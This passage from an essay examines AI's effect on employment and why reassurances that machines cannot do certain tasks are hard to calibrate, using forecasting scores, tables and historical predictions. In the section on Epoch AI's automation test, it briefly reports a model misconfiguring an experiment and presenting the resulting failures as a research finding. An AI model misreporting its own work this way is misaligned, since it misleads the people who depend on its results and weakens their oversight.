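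They divided occupations into fifths by how exposed they are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

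Employment of young people fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. Economists made a similar distinction in 2003 between what we can and can't put into words, but it now seems to separate younger and older workers in the same profession.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one than ADP's records. Fortune (2026) lists critics' other explanations, including higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology firms. Interest rates now look less convincing as an explanation, because they peaked well before the gap stopped growing, if it has stopped. The gap also remains when technology firms are left out.

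The pattern in France was similar but weaker. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations. But contracts also ended less often, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as comparable firms.

The evidence could mean that experience protects workers while machines struggle with unusual cases and responsibility, or that firms are keeping the staff they have in a slow job market. Either way, a prediction that a profession will survive is little help to a student who can't get a first job in it.

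### How long the remaining steps might last

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products and reorganise around them. A new model can appear in months, but the later steps depend on training, contracts and regulation. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors while they used one big motor in place of a steam engine. The large gains came about forty years later, when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors.

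Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's economic effects will take decades, and that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

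Most of this argument doesn't depend on machines lacking generality. A hospital would have to rewrite its procedures before using even a perfectly capable machine. Evidence from French firms partly supports the argument, since they adopted generative AI quickly but were slower to benefit from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, but only 31 per cent of those users had seen productivity gains.

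Critics of this view reply that firms adapt slowly partly because people still have to prepare, check and combine the machine's work. An agent that can work reliably for days makes much of that unnecessary. It can test its own code, find missing files and ask another agent to review the result, so the firm needs to change less. Early users quoted in Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model a capable engineer in its own right, able to deploy and debug whole systems. They were enthusiasts, so their accounts are weak evidence about ordinary firms.

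A test at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives some support to both sides. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the group's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge an employee's. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't produce an answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Somebody who knew the subject had to catch the mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next models also fell short of the standard.

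Epoch's staff know AI well and were happy to hand work over to it, so habit can't explain much of why they still had their jobs in late 2026. AI still lacked abilities that those jobs required. But they had to drop one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and they have since partly automated that step. At least in a small organisation that is willing to automate, this protection can end almost as soon as AI can do the work well enough.

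If the surveyor's software no longer needs watching, each valuation takes her only the hour at the house, and she can do 38 a week. If owners then film their own rooms and she needs just six minutes to check for anything odd, she can do 380 a week, as many as a hundred surveyors used to do, even if the check requires as much common sense as ever.

The other ninety-nine would have to find different work. Mazeika and colleagues point out that calculators could not do the new jobs of the people they replaced, but a machine with general abilities might.

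## Why are reassurances based on generality hard to calibrate?

Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Weather forecasters get good at this because they learn the next day whether they were right. Armstrong and colleagues cite research on experts in many fields, which found that judgment gets much worse when such feedback is late or missing. Somebody who assures translators that machines will lack common sense for the next thirty years gets feedback only once, probably too late to improve their other forecasts. Most people who give such assurances also don't state a probability.

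### What the claims leave out

Many old reassurances contain terms that nobody defined. The 1955 congressional subcommittee expected automation to have no significant effect on most service workers, but it didn't say how many lost jobs would count as significant.

Forecasts can differ widely even when the definitions are fairly careful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two median dates from one survey of AI researchers. The researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Slow firms and strict laws might explain some of the gap, but 69 years seems like a lot for them to explain. Asking the same question in a different way can move the answers by another 10 to 15 years.

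A test score is more exact, but it can shift too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that new versions of a test don't always keep the old scale, and that evaluators change their procedures. Suppose somebody had predicted that no model would score 90 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games by the end of November 2026. The prediction would be right if judged by GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, but wrong if judged by its score on the adapted one.

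Leaving out the time horizon makes a reassurance even harder to calibrate. The Royal Bank of Canada's claim about the brain's versatility held for decades and then failed, and a reader in 1956 couldn't tell whether the bank meant it to hold for five years or forever. Much newer claims have the same problem. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that even the strongest language models "still can't compete" with leading human forecasters on questions about politics or society. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks this was probably true at the time but that the models have since come close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a regular contest in which the best forecasting programs trailed professionals by about 20 points per question in the spring of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026. The later gap could easily be luck. De Neufville's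 statement was a correct gap premise, but anyone who took "still" to cover the next five years would have been misled.

Optimists also leave out time horizons. At a panel discussion in 1961, after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky bet on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait?" John McCarthy, another pioneer, reportedly estimated in 1978 that domestic robots were between five and 500 years away. His estimate was honest, but the range was so wide that almost nothing could have contradicted it.

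Many sceptics knew one method well and stated its limits as the limits of all machines. Bar-Hillel did this with the learning programs of 1962, Taube with rules written by people, and Dreyfus, on one reading, with digital computers. According to Muehlhauser, Claude Shannon complained in 1961 that people arguing about machine thought didn't distinguish between the computers then in use, experimental ones and later generations.

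Stating probabilities makes it easier to spot the mistake of treating doubt about one method as doubt about all methods. Suppose a critic is 95 per cent sure that the current method won't produce good translations within thirty years, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will find another method that does. The chance of good machine translation is then 24 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), nearly five times the 5 per cent chance for the current method alone.

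People also judge what a task requires by how they do it themselves, as Hofstadter did with chess. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright recalls making this mistake about language. In 1983 he thought a machine would need programmers to build in the connection between words and their meanings. Language models learn that connection from text, without being given even a dictionary.

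This kind of guess misled optimists too. Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. They think its organisers trusted human intuition about which tasks are hard. Computers could already do calculations that few people could manage, so the organisers didn't expect parsing English, which children do easily, to be much harder.

### A long quiet record

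Suppose that somebody does attach a probability to a reassurance and repeats it every year. Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

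Suppose four people forecast every year whether a machine will do a certain task for the first time that year, and it happens in year 50. The table also gives their logarithmic scores, where lower is again better. The score for each year is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Chance given every year | Brier score after 49 years | Brier score after 50 years | Logarithmic score after 49 years | Logarithmic score after 50 years |
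|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.139 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0260 | 0.105 | 0.149 |

For 49 years, the person who says "never" has the best Brier and logarithmic scores. In year 50 she is completely wrong, but her Brier score is still almost as good as that of the person who said 2 per cent, and better than that of the person who said 10, because a single forecast can add at most 1 to the total before averaging. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so ruling out something that then happens brings an infinite penalty that no number of earlier correct forecasts can offset. This harsh penalty may better reflect the interests of a worker who didn't retrain because somebody told her there was no risk.

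If a machine that can do the task had a 2 per cent chance of appearing each year, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of going 49 years without one (0.98⁴⁹). At 1 per cent a year, it would be 61 per cent. Half a century without such a machine is therefore only weak evidence that the yearly chance is zero rather than small. This calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same every year, but computers became millions of times faster.

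Forecasting tournaments can also reward people for expecting nothing to happen. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) for predictions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to come due. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

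AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. The 2.3 per cent forecast earns a Brier score of 0.95, hardly better than the score of 1 for a forecast of zero.

### Tasks that fall together

Reassurances often list tasks that machines supposedly cannot do. Suppose a list has ten tasks, and machines have a 10 per cent chance of mastering each one within a decade. The chance that they will master all ten depends on how the tasks are linked.

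| Outcome after ten years | If the tasks are independent | If one advance decides all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No task falls | 35% | 90% |
| One or two fall | 58% | 0% |
| All ten fall | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Average number that fall | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each task on a list has a 10 per cent chance of being done by machines within a decade. A forecaster who gives each task that chance is calibrated whether the tasks are independent or all depend on one advance, and the expected Brier score is 0.09 either way. Scoring the tasks one at a time therefore can't show whether the forecaster understood how they were linked. If they all depend on one advance, machines will probably do none of them within the decade, which makes the list look safer than it is.

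Narrow machines mostly take over tasks one at a time. Deep Blue could beat the world champion at chess, but it was no threat to translators. But if ten reassurances all depend on machines lacking common sense, a machine that acquires it undermines all ten. Something like this happened in the early 2020s, when the same few language models became able to draft legal briefs, answer questions about novels and write decent jokes.

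In practice, the links between tasks are only partial. Epoch AI notes that scores on five different AI tests are correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying capability. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee expects a big correlation between AI progress and the spread of driverless cars, although he thinks regulation will slow their rollout from city to city. Robot hands, however, improved much more slowly than language models. But even a partial link greatly raises the chance of losing all ten tasks. If a shared advance accounts for just half of each task's 10 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, or 500 million times what it would be if the tasks were independent.

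Linked failures are especially bad for people who rely on a second skill. A translator in 2015 might have seen copywriting as her fallback. Ten years later, freelance translation and writing jobs were both disappearing because of the same models.

### Which claims people remember

The old forecasts we have are those that someone had a reason to record or repeat. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors assembled the original collection while working with an institute co-founded by one of those futurists. Muehlhauser warns that it may be a "heavily biased sample" because it mostly contains forecasts that were easy to find. The great majority of early AI publications contain no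 forecast, and he thinks sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write one than optimists did.

Some famous claims may never have been made. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations. People still cite the article as a typical example of early hype.

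Failed denials are memorable too. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the company's model 247, which held ten people. But nobody collects correct and boring denials, such as a statement from 1960 that no robot would be cutting hair by 1980. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus are famous partly for their boldness, so their mistakes may make ordinary sceptics look more wrong than they were.

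Selection can also make the optimists look worse, because a few loud predictions are not a fair sample of what people expected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's about machines smarter than any human.

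Asking a whole group the same question avoids much of this bias. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Nearly three quarters correctly expected it to take more than 20 years, although people remember the period for its optimists.

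For several decades, sceptics were right about timing far more often than optimists. Simon's forecasts for 1967 failed, as did many predicted dates for driverless cars. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would reach the level of a baby Newton, and soon surpass it, by 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994. Armstrong and colleagues looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found them little better than random guesses. Over a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalls checking well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding them generally wrong.

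AI's past failures were a good reason to doubt the next confident forecast of a date, but a poor basis for predicting another standstill. In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) described a pattern of early success, philosophical criticism, and difficulties or stagnation that had begun in 1958 and again in 1988, and he saw a third round of criticism starting in 2018. Two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a cycle. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and nothing like the earlier stagnation followed.

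### How recent forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd has some interest in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, but he also judges several of his own forecasts too slow.

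| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2025 | 40% (median in the survey that Epoch AI analysed) | 40.7% |
| The same by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
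| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem in 2025 | 2% (median in the same survey) | About 0.6% |

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI scores on two hard tests a year later. Forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent on one, a set of competition maths problems, but the best model scored 50 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that forecasters underestimated progress again in his contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated it even more.

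The largest recent error was about research mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although formal validation may take years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. The Metaculus (2024) question on this also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a forecaster who was right about the mathematics could still be scored as wrong if publication was slow.

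Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he expected progress to slow to its pre-2024 pace, and partly because he misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, linear growth would take it to 12 per cent after four more years, but continued doubling would take it to 64. Shannon warned of this mistake in 1963, writing that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially.

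Not every group was too cautious. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed predicted 2025 test scores quite well, though they expected only about half the revenue that the AI companies reached. They were unusually confident about AI, and half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander reviewed forecasts that 352 AI experts had made in 2016 and judged them "just right" overall.

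Forecasters did better at predicting AI's wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little change in economic output or employment by now, which fits what happened to radiologists.

Todd's list of misses is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Scores in mathematics and programming probably rose because of the same few advances, and the revenue followed from them, so the list may include only one or two independent surprises. Eighteen months of fast progress can't show that AI will keep beating forecasts, just as decades of poor translations didn't show that machines would never translate well. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term risks, so we can't use people's recent records to decide whose forecasts about 2050 to trust.

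### A reassurance rewritten

Here is the Royal Bank of Canada's reassurance of about 1956, next to a version that a car mechanic could use in December 2026.

| | The bank's version | The mechanic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Operations that require judgment and skill | Finding and repairing faults in the cars that people bring to an ordinary independent garage |
| Standard | None | The machine fixes at least 80 of 100 cars, taken in the order they arrive, for no more than the garage would charge. Nobody touches the cars or controls the machine remotely |
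| Scope | Machines in general | Any machine, including types that nobody has invented yet |
| Horizon | None | The end of 2036 |
| Probability | None | 80% that no machine meets the standard |

The 80 per cent is a judgment, but the mechanic can see how to arrive at it. He or she might start with a 40 per cent chance that robots will have hands good enough for unfamiliar mechanical work by 2036, and an even chance that, if they do, one of them will also meet the garage's standard in time. That gives a 20 per cent chance that a machine succeeds and an 80 per cent chance that none does. Somebody who thinks robot hands will improve faster can raise the first number and keep the second.

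How long the claim has to hold matters a great deal to a worker relying on it. If he is 30 and the risk of it failing stays at 20 per cent per decade, the chance that it will hold for the 35 years until he retires is only about 46 per cent (0.8³·⁵).

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence should lead to a new forecast. One of their examples is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. For the mechanic, the most important evidence would be an independent test in which a robot replaces parts on machines it has never handled before. If a robot passed this test by 2030, the chance that the claim holds would fall from 80 to about 50 per cent, even if no robot had yet repaired a car. If nothing similar had happened by the end of 2031, the chance would rise to nearly 90 per cent, assuming the breakthrough was equally likely in any of the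 ten years.

A company's video of its own robot should hardly change the figure, and neither should another high score on a fault-diagnosis test, since language models can already suggest why an air conditioner blows warm. Progress in mathematics or programming matters somewhat more, because the same AI might speed up research on robots. The number of employed mechanics is a poor guide, since garages might keep them long after a machine could do the repairs, or might need fewer of them because electric cars have fewer parts that wear out.
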